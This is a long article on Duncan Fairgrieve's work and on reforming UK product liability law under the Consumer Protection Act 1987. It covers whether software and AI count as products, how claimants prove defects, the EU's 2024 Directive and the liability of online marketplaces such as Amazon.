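# Duncan Fairgrieve on reforming UK product liability law for software and AI

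## The 1987 Act, Fairgrieve's role and the Law Commission's review

Duncan Fairgrieve is a comparative lawyer who specialises in product liability, the law that lets people claim compensation when a defective product injures them or damages their property. He has been a fellow of the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), a research institute in London, since 2001, and is professor of comparative law at Université Paris Dauphine-PSL. He also practises as a barrister in London and an avocat in Paris. According to his chambers' profile, 1 Crown Office Row's *Duncan Fairgrieve KC (Honoris Causa)*, he has worked on many of the landmark product cases in England and France, involving products such as medicines, yachts and tobacco.

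Part 1 of the Consumer Protection Act 1987 (the 1987 Act) makes producers liable for damage that defective products cause. Parliament passed it to implement an EU law, Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive). The EU is replacing that law with Directive (EU) 2024/2853 (the 2024 Directive), which extends to software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The United Kingdom left the EU before this change and still has the 1980s rules. In July 2025 the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, took on a review of how to update them.

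Fairgrieve wrote *Product Liability* with Richard Goldberg, and his chambers call it the leading practitioner text. Oxford University Press published the third edition in 2020, although BIICL's *Professor Duncan Fairgrieve* still describes that edition as work in progress. The book came out before the EU adopted the 2024 Directive and before the Law Commission began its review, so it cannot show what either author thinks of them. In 2018 the European Commission appointed Fairgrieve to an expert group to review how the 1985 Directive was working and draft guidance on it.

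Much of Fairgrieve's visible part in the British debate has been through BIICL's Product Liability Forum, which he directs. BIICL launched the forum in 2004 for practising lawyers, companies, academics, regulators, civil servants and consumer representatives. In *Product Liability Forum*, BIICL describes it as independent of any sector and not a lobby group. A meeting there is therefore evidence of who was talking to whom, but not of what Fairgrieve or BIICL wants the law to be.

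### How a claim under the 1987 Act works

Suppose the lid of a kettle comes off as its owner pours, and boiling water scalds her hand. The 1987 Act imposes strict liability, so she does not have to prove that the defendant was at fault. She must show that the kettle had a defect, that she suffered damage of a kind the Act covers, and that the defect caused it. She must also bring her claim against a defendant the Act makes liable, and do so within the time limit.

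The first step, showing that the kettle is a product, is easy because section 1 of the 1987 Act defines a product as "any goods or electricity". A component counts as a product too, so if a faulty thermostat had caused the accident, she could sue the thermostat's maker as well as the kettle's and recover the whole sum from either. A downloaded program fits the definition much less clearly, and the argument about software and AI starts from that problem.

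A defect is harder to establish. Under section 3 a product has a defect if its safety "is not such as persons generally are entitled to expect". The standard is what the public is entitled to expect, which can be more or less than this owner expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the marketing, the instructions and warnings, the uses the producer could reasonably foresee, and when the producer supplied the product. A lid that drops off at an ordinary pouring angle would very probably make the kettle defective. If she had filled the kettle far above a clearly marked line, or used it to heat cooking oil, the producer would have a stronger argument that it was not defective. If the producer brought out a model with a locking lid a year later, that alone would not make the older kettle defective.

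The 1987 Act covers death, personal injury and damage to property, but it limits claims for property damage. The owner of a defective kettle cannot claim the price of the kettle itself. She can claim for a worktop it ruins only if the worktop is of a type ordinarily meant for private use and she intended it mainly for her own private use. She also gets nothing for property damage if the award would be £275 or less. If the kettle belonged to a café, an employee with a scalded hand could claim under the Act, but the café could not claim for its counter.

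The owner must also show that the defect caused the damage, at least in part. If her own carelessness contributed, the court can reduce her compensation. An engineer can examine a kettle's lid and say why it failed, but complex products are harder to assess. The Law Commission's project page, *Product liability*, notes that there are few reported cases under the Act, and that those few suggest claimants may face serious difficulty in proving defect and causation where the technology is complicated. It also reports uncertainty about what courts should consider when they decide whether a product is defective. Both problems affect the Act's original promise of a simple route to compensation for people who know far less about a product than its maker does.

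Three kinds of defendant carry the main liability: the manufacturer, a business that presents itself as the producer by putting its own name or brand on the kettle, and a business that imports the kettle into the United Kingdom to supply it in the course of trade. A Brexit amendment that took effect at the end of 2020 added "the United Kingdom" to the importer rule, so a firm that brings in kettles from Germany now counts as an importer. The shop that sold the kettle is liable only if the owner cannot work out who the producer or importer is and asks the shop within a reasonable time, and the shop fails to name one of them or its own supplier. No contract term or notice can exclude any of this liability.

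A defendant then has six possible defences, and has to prove whichever one it relies on:

- The defect came from complying with a legal requirement.
- The defendant never supplied the product to anyone.
- The defendant supplied it outside any business and without a view to profit, like a neighbour who gives away a home-made appliance.
- The defect did not exist when the defendant supplied the product, for example because a later repairer bent the lid.
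- Scientific and technical knowledge at the time would not have allowed a producer of such goods to discover the defect.
- The defendant made only a component, and the fault lay wholly in the design of the finished product or in the instructions of its producer.

The fourth and fifth defences depend on the circumstances at the time of supply. This works well for a kettle, which leaves the factory in its final form, but less well for a product that the maker keeps altering for years.

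A claim can also fail because it is brought too late. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* gives the general limit for an injury claim as three years from the later of two dates: when the claim arose and when the claimant knew enough to bring it. Section 11A of the Limitation Act 1980 also sets a long-stop, which extinguishes the claim ten years after the time of supply, whenever the harm appears. Suppose the manufacturer sold the kettle to a British importer in March 2016, the importer sold it to a shop in June, and the owner bought it in December. The ten years would run from the earlier sales rather than from her purchase. If the lid failed in September 2026, she would have no claim under the 1987 Act against any of the sellers, even though she had owned the kettle for less than ten years. She could still sue in negligence, but she would have to prove fault.

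### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 consultation

Fairgrieve's forum discussed the weak points of this scheme some years before the Law Commission took them up. In January 2019, while the United Kingdom was still in the EU, he convened BIICL's *PLF Meeting* on whether the 1985 Directive could cope with AI, faulty apps and products that run on algorithms. The speakers on the programme included Herbert Zech, a specialist in technology and liability then at the University of Basel, and an insurer from Chubb. He also convened BIICL's *PLF Event* (2021), scheduled for May 2021, on online marketplaces, which are websites where other traders sell goods to consumers. Two of its speakers, Christoph Busch and Catherine Sharkey, later co-wrote a long article with him on the same subject.

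The idea of a British review also dates from 2021, when the Law Commission consulted on its 14th Programme of Law Reform, the list of projects it plans to take on. The law firm Osborne Clarke reports that the consultation showed support for reforming the 1987 Act. Meanwhile, the government had started a review of product *safety* law, which governs what businesses may sell and what regulators can do about dangerous goods. It issued a call for evidence in March 2021 and a fuller consultation on 2 August 2023. According to Weightmans' *Product liability*, the government's response to the call for evidence acknowledged the effect of AI and online marketplaces. The 2023 consultation also touched on liability, but the government never used the safety review to reform the 1987 Act.

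By November 2023 the Law Commission was planning its own project. Fairgrieve convened BIICL's *Where now for Product Liability in the UK?* (2023), a closed meeting held with the Commission on 14 November, so that forum members could discuss the plan with Sarah Green, then the commissioner for commercial and common law. Officials from the Office for Product Safety and Standards, the government's product safety regulator, were also due to attend.

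Fairgrieve, Busch and colleagues (2024) observed in *Product Liability and Online Marketplaces* that the UK authorities had still not launched a formal review. They called the country's position "somewhat paradoxical" because it was keeping outdated legislation that came from the EU just as the EU prepared to update the original. The article has ten authors from several countries, so the remark is not Fairgrieve's alone. It is a complaint about delay and gives little indication of what a new British law should contain.

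On 21 July 2025 a new safety statute, the Product Regulation and Metrology Act, received royal assent, but it left strict liability unchanged (Baker McKenzie, 2026). The Law Commission launched its review on 31 July. In its announcement, it said the main reason was that the range of products, especially digital ones, had changed a great deal in nearly forty years and the law had not kept pace. Ministers seem to have hoped for a quick review, since they expected an initial report during 2026, according to Freshfields' *Changes on the horizon*.

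The Commission first sent out a short questionnaire, with answers due by 31 December 2025. It asked in general terms how the regime should change and, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*, which possible reforms worried people, and why. On 8 December the Commission published its terms of reference, which already described the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose", partly because of AI. By then, the main open question was how to reform it.

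Most of the seven issues in the Law Commission's *Product Liability* terms of reference correspond to a step in the kettle claim:

1. Whether "product" should include software without a physical medium, such as a download, and what should happen when the producer or someone else modifies a product.
2. Whether the definition of defect needs to change, given how hard claimants find it to prove one and how AI behaves.
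3. Whether the Act should define "producer" differently or reach more of the businesses in a supply chain.
4. Whether ten years is too short a long-stop for harm that stays hidden, and how to apply it to products that receive repeated updates.
5. Whether the "State of the Art" defence still works for such products.
6. Whether the burden on claimants is too heavy, in particular where even an AI system's developers cannot explain what it did.
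7. Whether "damage" should include the destruction or corruption of data.

In the fifth item, the Commission uses "State of the Art" for the rule that a later, safer product does not by itself make an earlier one defective. Readers who know the phrase from elsewhere could easily confuse this rule, which is part of the 1987 Act's definition of defect, with the Act's separate defence based on the limits of scientific knowledge.

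The Commission wants to protect people from harm without discouraging innovation, and it lists the adoption of new technology as something the review will consider. The 1987 Act also applies in Scotland, and Northern Ireland has the same regime under a separate order, but the review concerns only the law of England and Wales. The Commission has undertaken to consult people in Scotland and Northern Ireland and to record any relevant differences.

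Solène Rowan, who now holds the Commission's commercial and common law post, and David Roberts, a lawyer on the team, were on the programme for a public webinar about the project on 19 January 2026. The European Law Institute's *Product Liability Reform* (2026) lists BIICL as a partner in the event but does not list Fairgrieve among the speakers.

BIICL's own meeting, *Reforming UK Product Liability Law* (2026), followed on 4 February. The institute organised it jointly with the Law Commission to discuss the new project, particularly digital products and AI. Lord Justice Stuart-Smith, a judge of the Court of Appeal, was to chair it, with Rowan and Roberts again as the speakers. Only forum members and invited guests could attend, and BIICL told them to ask Fairgrieve for a place. He was not listed as a speaker. The notice was published in advance and doesn't record what anyone said, so it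 is not evidence that the Commission's later proposals were discussed that evening or that Fairgrieve shaped them there.

Freshfields' *London International Disputes Week* (2026) announced Fairgrieve and Rowan for a panel on product liability on 4 June. It listed Fairgrieve as a member of his chambers, without mentioning BIICL, and did not indicate what position he planned to take.

BIICL's *Product Liability Law* listing, which goes back to January 2019, also contains no BIICL report on reforming the 1987 Act, or on software or AI. Nearly all its entries are for meetings, several of them about the 2024 Directive or the proposals that led to it. Mark Beamish, the European Commission official whom BIICL credits with drafting the Directive, updated the forum on the reform in March 2022 and was on the programme again in July 2024 and November 2025. BIICL's notice for the November 2025 meeting,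 *Assessing the new Product Liability Directive*, lists a panel made up mostly of practising lawyers and business representatives, with one speaker from a French patients' organisation. The few written items deal with Covid-19, collective actions and commercial contracts.

The Law Commission opened its full consultation on 8 October 2026. Its provisional proposals would bring software and AI systems within the definition of a product and add online marketplaces to the businesses that a claimant can sue. They would keep the existing defences, with some updates. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027. The report will make recommendations to Parliament, but the 1987 Act will not change without new legislation.

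In the Budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, drawing on the Law Commission's review, as Alexander Martin reported in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches* (2026). It has not said which department will run the consultation, or whether it is considering compensation claims, legal duties on software vendors, or both.

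The Commission has asked for responses from legal academics and barristers' chambers, among others. Fairgrieve belongs to both groups, but as of early December 2026, neither he nor BIICL appears to have published a response.

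## Treating software and AI as products and proving them defective

### Why a download may fall outside the 1987 Act

Under the 1987 Act, whether a faulty program is a product may depend on how it reaches the user. Apart from electricity, a product has to be goods, which section 45 defines to include substances, growing crops, things attached to land, and ships, aircraft and vehicles. Everything on that list is physical. If a faulty program controls a kettle's thermostat, the owner can sue over the kettle. If the program comes on a disc, the user can argue that the disc containing it is the defective product. If she downloads it, she receives nothing physical and may have no claim under the Act.

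No English court appears to have decided whether software is a product under the 1987 Act, so lawyers rely on cases from other fields. In one, the computer company ICL supplied St Albans council with a program that overstated the local population, so the council set its local tax too low. The Court of Appeal found for the council in 1996. Sir Iain Glidewell thought that a disc carrying a program was goods but that the program alone was not. An ICL employee had copied the program onto the council's computer and kept the disc, so on this view the council had received no goods. It still won because the contract obliged ICL to supply a program that worked. White (1997), in *Caveat Vendor?*, called the legal status of software a "vexed question". That status matters more in injury cases, because an injured person often has no contract with the developer.

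The Court of Appeal took a similar view of downloads in 2018, in a dispute over whether an agent promoting software was selling "goods". According to SCL's *Is Software Goods, or even Property?*, Lady Justice Gloster accepted an analogy between software and an electronic database, which the court had earlier refused to treat as something a person can physically possess. She had some reservations, because New Zealand and Australia had already legislated for digital products, which she thought somewhat far-sighted. In September 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held in the same case that downloaded software could be goods, at least if the customer pays for a perpetual licence. That ruling concerned the rights of sales agents and does not settle what "goods" means in the 1987 Act.

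Three months earlier, the same court had decided a case under the 1985 Directive itself. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice was hurt. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Bexis, a writer on the American Drug and Device Law blog, considers the court's decisions on computerised information arguably inconsistent. Even if software is a product, a developer might argue that its app only gives information. The barristers' chambers 2TG (2022) also consider it unsettled where a product ends and a service begins when a connected device depends on both.

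The mention of electricity can be used to argue for or against treating software as a product. Lawmakers evidently considered things without physical form and named only one, which suggests that they meant to exclude the rest. Felix Winter sets out a different reading, that they named electricity to stop national rules about physical form from narrowing the law. Winter also argues from the purpose of the 1985 Directive that strict liability encourages manufacturers to take care and that there is no good reason to exempt software developers.

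### Fairgrieve's reasons for settling the question

In *Is Software a Product under the Product Liability Directive?* (2019), Fairgrieve and Eleonora Rajneri, an academic at the University of Eastern Piedmont, looked at how EU member states and scholars had answered that question. The paper is about the 1985 Directive, which refers to "all movables", rather than the 1987 Act, which uses the word "goods". They found it striking that the question was still open, and called this "clearly an unacceptable position" because new technology had become so prominent in the economy.

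Fairgrieve and Rajneri gave two reasons for clarifying the law: it would improve consumer protection and give industry more legal certainty. Any clear rule would provide certainty, even one that software is never a product, but consumers would gain only if software counted as a product. In their abstract they call for clarification without saying whether software should count, but their point about consumers makes little sense unless it does. They hoped that the European Commission would deal with the question in the review and guidelines that Fairgrieve's expert group was working on, but the EU eventually changed the law instead.

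The think tank ECIPE opposed that change. Its *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU* argues that standalone software cannot physically act on a person or property, that bugs are a normal part of software development, that developers can fix them remotely, and that developers often have no control over how others build their software into larger systems. The argument about control has some force, although thermostat makers are in much the same position and are already liable for their products. The argument about physical action is weaker, because a patient can still take the wrong dose of a medicine on a program's recommendation.

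### What the public is entitled to expect

A claimant whose software counted as a product would still have to prove a defect, which under the 1987 Act depends on what people are entitled to expect. Legal 500 calls this test flexible because it has to fit everything from toys to medical devices. One critic quoted by 2TG called it "at best circular and at worst empty". The Act gives no independent way to work out what people are entitled to expect, so judges have had to do that themselves, mostly in cases about blood and artificial hips.

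In 2001, in *A v National Blood Authority*, Mr Justice Burton held that blood infected with hepatitis C was defective. Doctors knew of the risk and at first had no way to screen for it, but the public had not accepted that some bags would carry the virus. Burton considered it irrelevant whether the supplier could have avoided the infection. Mr Justice Hickinbottom took a different approach in *Wilkes v DePuy* (2016), in which a patient lost a claim over a steel hip component that fractured some three years after surgery. He was willing to weigh a product's benefits against its risks and to consider whether the maker could practicably have made it safer.

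Later claimants also failed to prove a defect. In *Gee v DePuy* (2018), patients complained that their metal hips shed debris that damaged the surrounding tissue. The judge held that shedding debris was not in itself a defect, and that the patients had not shown a materially higher risk of early failure than with comparable implants. In *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), the Supreme Court held that neither regulators' warnings nor the maker's withdrawal of a hip proved it defective when later statistics did not support the concern. Fairgrieve and Goldberg's textbook has a chapter on the requirements of a defect, but the third edition appeared two years before *Hastings*.

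The choice between the 2001 and 2016 approaches would matter a great deal for AI. Suppose a program that reads scans misses one tumour in a thousand, while radiologists miss two. Under *Wilkes*, a court could weigh the lives the program saves and find no defect, and a patient whose tumour was missed would get no compensation. Under *National Blood Authority*, the patient would argue that the public had never accepted those misses. That argument is harder to make about AI than about blood, because an infected bag of blood differs from the other bags, while every copy of a program is the same.

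### What AI adds to the problem of proof

The Law Commission's terms of reference list three difficulties that AI creates for claimants: it is opaque, it is autonomous and adaptive, and its defects may arise after supply.

A claim over an opaque system can still succeed. In *Ide v ATB Sales* (2008), a case about a bicycle handlebar that snapped, the Court of Appeal held that the rider did not have to explain how the defect came about. He had to show that a defect, rather than his fall, broke the handlebar. Someone harmed by an AI system could try the same argument, but she would usually have more explanations to rule out, such as a mistake in what she typed or bad data from another company. When an expert tests the system, it may give a different answer, or the developer may already have replaced it. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), Parliament's Joint Committee on Human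 Rights concluded that gaps in the present law will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. It also thought that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems.

Autonomy makes it harder to decide what people are entitled to expect. A kettle's safety depends on fixed features such as its lid. Mindy Duffourc's abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior* (2026) points out that AI products have "behavior", and that the law sets standards of behaviour for people and companies but not for products. A court could ask how a careful professional would have answered the same query, but that comes close to the fault test that strict liability was meant to replace. It could instead look at error rates, as in the hip cases, but a claimant would then need statistics on a system that might have changed several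 times since the accident. The 1987 Act does not let a developer exclude liability by a notice, but it does require courts to consider any warnings. Since everyone also knows that AI makes mistakes, a developer might argue that nobody was entitled to expect reliable answers.

The third difficulty is that an AI system may be safe when the developer supplies it but become dangerous later, because of an update or because it has learned from new data. The 1987 Act judges safety by what people were entitled to expect at the time of supply, so the later fault may not count. The claimant could argue that each update is a new supply, but if she downloaded the update, it may not count as goods. The timing problem also affects software inside physical products. An insulin pump is certainly goods, but a bad update sent over the internet does not show that the pump was unsafe when its maker supplied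 it.

### The Taskforce's view of the present law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts supported by the Ministry of Justice, published a statement in 2026 on how English private law applies to harm from AI. It had consulted on a draft until 13 February, and HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* lists liability without fault among the draft's questions. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the Taskforce concluded in the final version that the 1987 Act will generally apply to AI only where it is part of a physical product, such as a self-driving car, and not where a business supplies it purely as software or as a service.

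Someone injured by standalone software would therefore usually have to rely on a contract or prove negligence. The Taskforce thinks that the common law, which judges develop case by case, is flexible enough to handle such claims. For instance, if a developer failed to keep records, a court could draw inferences against it, and experts could run simulations to see what the system would have done with different inputs. The Taskforce also thinks that a developer who has issued updates to deal with risks may be more likely to owe users a duty of care. A&O Shearman note that this could discourage developers from issuing updates, but think that the danger of leaving a known fault unfixed will probably outweigh that incentive.

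The Law Commission is less confident about the present position. Freshfields report that the Commission identified potential "liability gaps" in its earlier discussion paper on AI. The Taskforce was describing the existing law, while the Commission is considering how to change it. Even under a flexible law of negligence, a claimant cannot recover damages from a developer that took reasonable care. Negligence is also unlikely to help against the company that built the underlying general-purpose model, because the Taskforce doubts that such a developer would owe a duty for uses it could not foresee. If the 1987 Act covered AI systems, a claimant could argue that the model was a defective component and sue its developer without proving fault.

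### The 2024 Directive and the Law Commission's proposals

The 2024 Directive lists software as a product. Baird (2025) explains that this includes apps, AI systems and firmware, as well as connected services such as health monitoring that relies on a device's sensors. Software is covered whether the user downloads it or runs it on the supplier's servers. However, information alone is not a product, and the Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The Law Commission provisionally proposes much the same for software and AI systems, and would count a download as a supply.

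The 2024 Directive still treats a product as defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and now also if it lacks the safety that EU or national law requires. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning, its interaction with other products, and cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If the manufacturer keeps control after the sale, such as through updates, the court assesses the product as it was when that control ended. This closes most of the gap for defects that appear after supply. The Law Commission proposes "a clearer and more structured framework" for defect and would clarify who is liable after a substantial modification. Its list of key proposals does not set out the factors in that framework or define "substantial". The definition could matter a lot for software, because changing one line of code can make a safe program dangerous.

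The EU's rules on evidence work in stages. A claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must then presume a defect in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered.
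- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary use.

If the claimant has proved a defect, and her injury is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must presume causation. If proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, the court must presume a defect, causation or both, provided she shows that each thing presumed is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Henderson Chambers (2022) described the original proposal as reversing the burden of proof in complex cases, but the Directive as adopted still requires the claimant to show that likelihood. Hogan Lovells said more cautiously that the law still divides risk between the parties, but that the balance appears to be shifting.

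England needs the disclosure rule less than many EU countries do, because parties to English litigation must already disclose relevant documents, including ones that damage their own case. But disclosing an opaque system's code and logs may not reveal why it failed, and a presumption would help most in such cases.

The Law Commission proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a risk-sharing mechanism for "cases involving exceptional evidential difficulties". The presumption would require the court to treat the product as defective unless the defendant proved otherwise. The Commission's list mentions only defect, so the claimant might still have to prove causation, which the EU's presumptions also cover. The word "exceptional" may also limit the proposal. The EU's fallback depends on how hard proof is for the particular claimant, and a court could find it excessively hard in every case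 about a certain kind of AI. If such cases became common, a British court might not regard the difficulty as exceptional.

The list does not explain how the parties would share the risk. English law has a precedent in its asbestos cases. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords let workers with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, sue employers who had increased their risk, even though nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease. Four years later it held that each employer should pay only for its share of the risk, but Parliament promptly reversed that for mesothelioma. If the Commission intends something similar, a claimant could recover part of her loss when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas a presumption would give her all of it or nothing.

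### Platform design as a product

The Law Commission's definition would expressly include "the design components and features" of social media and other online platforms. The EU's 2024 Directive has no such wording, and the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* considers whether the Directive will nevertheless extend to social media and AI chatbots.

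American claimants are already trying this approach. Caitlin Burke of Stanford analysed seventy complaints against companies including Meta, TikTok and YouTube over harm to adolescents (Legal Theory Blog, *Burke on Section 230 and Design Defects*, 2026). The claimants described notifications, recommendation systems and image filters as defective parts of a product. This helps them avoid Section 230, a US law that largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Results for digital products have been uneven. Duffourc notes that one online gambling app counted as a product in one state but not in another.

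English law has no immunity as broad as Section 230, but a court would probably still have to separate design from content. A harmful video is information, while a feature that plays the next one automatically is part of the software. A recommendation system is harder to classify because it does harm largely through the content it selects. Fairgrieve does not appear to have published a view on this, or on the Commission's proposed presumption and risk-sharing mechanism.

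### A dosing app under the three regimes

Suppose a woman with diabetes downloads an app that calculates her insulin dose from her blood sugar. It works well for a year. Then the developer issues an update with a mistake in it, and the app recommends twice the dose she needs. She takes it, loses consciousness and breaks her wrist.

Under the 1987 Act she would probably fail at the start, because on the Taskforce's view a downloaded app is not a product. If the app had come inside a glucose meter, the meter would be a product, but it would have been safe when its maker supplied it. She would have to sue in negligence and show that the developer had not taken reasonable care, perhaps because it had tested the update badly. The fact that the developer sent out updates might help her establish a duty of care.

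If she lived in France, and the developer had placed the app on the market after 9 December 2026, she could use the 2024 Directive, which would treat the app as a product. The developer controlled the update, so it could not defend itself by showing that the app had been safe a year earlier. She could seek the test records and a comparison of the two versions. If the developer withheld them, or if doubling the dose counted as an obvious malfunction, the court would presume a defect. The court would probably presume causation as well, because losing consciousness is a typical result of too much insulin. The developer could still win by proving that she had entered the wrong reading.

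The Law Commission's proposals would also make the app a product and the download a supply. But a small update might not count as a substantial modification. If it did not, she would need the new framework for defect, or the rule on supply, to take account of a fault introduced a year after she got the app. She might not need the presumption, since an expert could run the same reading through both versions and show that only the new one doubles the dose. If the app used an opaque AI model that gave the dangerous answer once and never repeated it, she would have a much stronger case that the difficulty of proof was exceptional.

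## Making online marketplaces liable for defective goods

A shopper whose phone charger explodes may discover that a factory in a distant country made it and a trader she had never heard of posted it. The online marketplace that took her order may be the only business she can practically pursue. *Product Liability and Online Marketplaces*, which Fairgrieve and colleagues published in BIICL's journal in April 2024, examines whether she should be able to sue the marketplace.

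Fairgrieve and his nine co-authors found that an injured buyer has little chance of succeeding against a marketplace in most of the countries they studied, and they called the law "ripe for reform". The co-authors include Busch, Sharkey (the corresponding author) and Erdem Büyüksagis, who teaches law in Turkey and Switzerland. The article credits some proposals to Busch or Büyüksagis by name but none to Fairgrieve, so its arguments can't be attributed to him individually.

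### Producer, importer or supplier

Under both the 1985 Directive and the 1987 Act, a marketplace can usually argue that it is not a producer, an importer or a supplier.

A marketplace that sells a charger under its own name is liable as the producer. But most of the products it lists come from other traders, and the ten authors doubt that its logo on the delivery box would make it liable as the producer if the charger's own packaging names the maker.

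Whether a marketplace is an importer may depend on whether it handles the goods. Some marketplaces provide fulfilment services, storing, packing and dispatching goods for other sellers. Belgian law might treat even brief possession as enough. Some German lawyers argue the opposite, because Germany's product safety statute puts fulfilment providers in a separate category from importers. If the seller posts a charger straight to the shopper from abroad, the marketplace has no part in bringing it into the country, and the argument that the marketplace is an importer is much weaker. There may then be no importer to sue, since a shopper who orders a charger for herself is not importing it for business.

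Marketplaces also deny that they supply other traders' goods. Even if a court disagreed, a marketplace with good records could avoid liability by naming the manufacturer, as a shop can. The 1987 Act does not require the named business to be in the United Kingdom or to be able to pay damages.

The Paris Court of Appeal considered these rules in November 2020, in a case about a charger that exploded and injured its buyer. The buyer had bought it on a French company's marketplace and sued that company, among others. The court held that the claimant had not shown the company to be the seller, producer or supplier, relying largely on the wording of the company's own documents. Its terms and conditions indicated that it was only an intermediary. Although it had received the payment, the purchase order stated that it was acting for a third-party seller, whom the order identified.

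An English court might find that wording less persuasive. Under section 46 of the 1987 Act, a business supplies goods if it sells them "as principal or agent", so a marketplace could not avoid liability merely by showing that it acted for someone else. The claimant would still have to prove that the marketplace sold the charger rather than only displaying the listing. Even then, the marketplace could avoid liability by naming the seller.

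### How American courts reached Amazon

In many American states, every business that sells a defective product, including the retailer, is strictly liable for it. Claimants have therefore tried to show that Amazon counts as a seller of other traders' goods. Before 2019 they always lost, usually because Amazon had too little control over the goods or never owned them.

Heather Oberdorf bought a dog collar from another trader on Amazon. The collar broke, the lead sprang back and blinded her in one eye, and nobody could find the trader. In *Oberdorf v Amazon* (2019), a federal appeals court held that Amazon was a seller under Pennsylvania law. It reasoned that Amazon was the only business in the chain she could pursue, was better placed than its customers to stop dangerous goods circulating, and could spread the cost of compensation through its charges. The court later set that ruling aside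 to rehear the case, and asked Pennsylvania's Supreme Court to decide the point. The parties settled before it answered, so *Oberdorf* is not a binding precedent.

Two Californian rulings have lasted longer. *Bolger v Amazon* (2020) concerned a laptop battery that exploded and burned its buyer. Amazon had stored and shipped the battery, and the state appeal court relied on Amazon's ability to make sellers improve safety. In *Loomis v Amazon* (2021), the same court applied strict liability to a hoverboard that caught fire, even though the seller had shipped it without using Amazon's warehouse.

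Other courts have disagreed. The Texas Supreme Court held in 2021 that Amazon was not the seller of goods it had never owned. Fairgrieve and colleagues acknowledge that only a handful of claims have succeeded, but they see a trend towards liability in several states. They also observe that, while these cases were developing, Amazon began offering American customers up to $1,000 for injuries or damage from other traders' products, and seems not to have done so elsewhere. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the litigation affected Amazon's policy.

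The American approach would be hard to copy in Britain. A Californian court can make Amazon liable by treating it like a shop, because shops there are strictly liable for defective goods they sell. A British shop can usually avoid liability by naming its supplier, so Parliament would have to make marketplaces more liable than shops to get the same result. It could justify this by arguing that a shop's goods can usually be traced through its supplier to an importer in Britain, whereas a marketplace often connects the buyer directly with a trader abroad.

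### Five possible grounds for liability

The ten authors set out five factors that lawmakers could use when they design a rule.

A marketplace might be liable because of its contractual role if it sells the goods itself or acts on a trader's behalf. Under European Commission guidance, the relevant facts include whether a shopper can buy directly on the site and whether the trader pays for advertising. The Paris court also considered the marketplace's role, but it relied on the documents.

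Liability could depend on whether an average consumer would think that the marketplace was providing the product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Wathelet* (2016), where it held that a garage could count as the seller of a car if it had not properly told the buyer that the car belonged to a private individual. This approach protects shoppers from being misled, but someone who knows who sold her a defective charger may still have nobody she can realistically sue.

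Busch would ask whether the marketplace controls the transaction. He draws on the American cases and on the Court of Justice's ruling that Uber had "decisive influence" over the conditions of its drivers' service. A court could consider whether the marketplace sets prices, takes payments, stores goods or can remove a listing. The Paris marketplace took the payment and could presumably have removed the charger from its site, so it would have found liability harder to avoid. Busch would also distinguish marketplaces that provide fulfilment services from those that do not. Under that distinction, Amazon might have avoided liability in *Loomis*.

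A larger marketplace can put more pressure on its sellers, which may justify giving it more responsibility. However, an injured buyer suffers the same harm whatever the marketplace's size.

If only marketplaces with fulfilment services faced liability, smaller firms might stop offering those services, while Amazon could afford to continue. The smaller firms' customers would then lose fast delivery and easy returns. A legislature can consider this effect when it writes the rule, but a judge could hardly use it to decide who pays for a particular injury.

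Control is the most suitable factor because it concerns what a marketplace can do to prevent the injury. But it is less predictable, because almost every marketplace controls some parts of a sale and leaves others to the trader. The article does not rank the five factors or draft a rule from them, and Fairgrieve does not appear to have published his own preference.

### Two ways out of the EU rule

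Fairgrieve and colleagues discussed a version of the new EU law in which the rule on liable businesses was Article 7. In the 2024 Directive it is Article 8, which works in this order:

1. The manufacturer is liable.
2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable too, as is any authorised representative, a business that the manufacturer has appointed in the EU to act for it.
3. If there is no importer or authorised representative in the EU, the fulfilment service provider is liable.
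4. If the claimant cannot identify any of these businesses in the EU, she can ask a distributor to name one, or to name its own supplier. A distributor that does not do so within a month is liable.
5. A marketplace that is only an intermediary is liable on the same terms as a distributor, but only if it presents the product or enables the sale in a way that would lead an average consumer to believe that it, or a trader under its authority or control, is providing the product.

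The condition in the last step comes from the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. The ten authors think marketplaces could easily get round it with a disclaimer. They had the same doubt about a similar clause that the European Law Institute drafted in 2022. A sentence buried in the terms might not be enough, because the test concerns the impression given by the whole transaction. But a clear label, such as "sold by" followed by the trader's name, would probably be enough if it were repeated on the order. The Paris marketplace's order identified the seller in this way, so the new test might not have helped that claimant.

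Their other objection is that a marketplace can avoid liability by naming another business. Distributors already do this under the 1985 Directive, and they almost always name their suppliers. The final text makes it somewhat harder, because the manufacturer, importer or other operator that the marketplace names must be in the EU, so naming a factory in China would not be enough. It is less clear whom a marketplace can name as "its own distributor", and it might argue that the term covers the foreign trader who used its site. The new Directive's preamble counts against that reading because it refers to identifying an operator in the EU. No court has settled the point, because the new rules do not apply yet.

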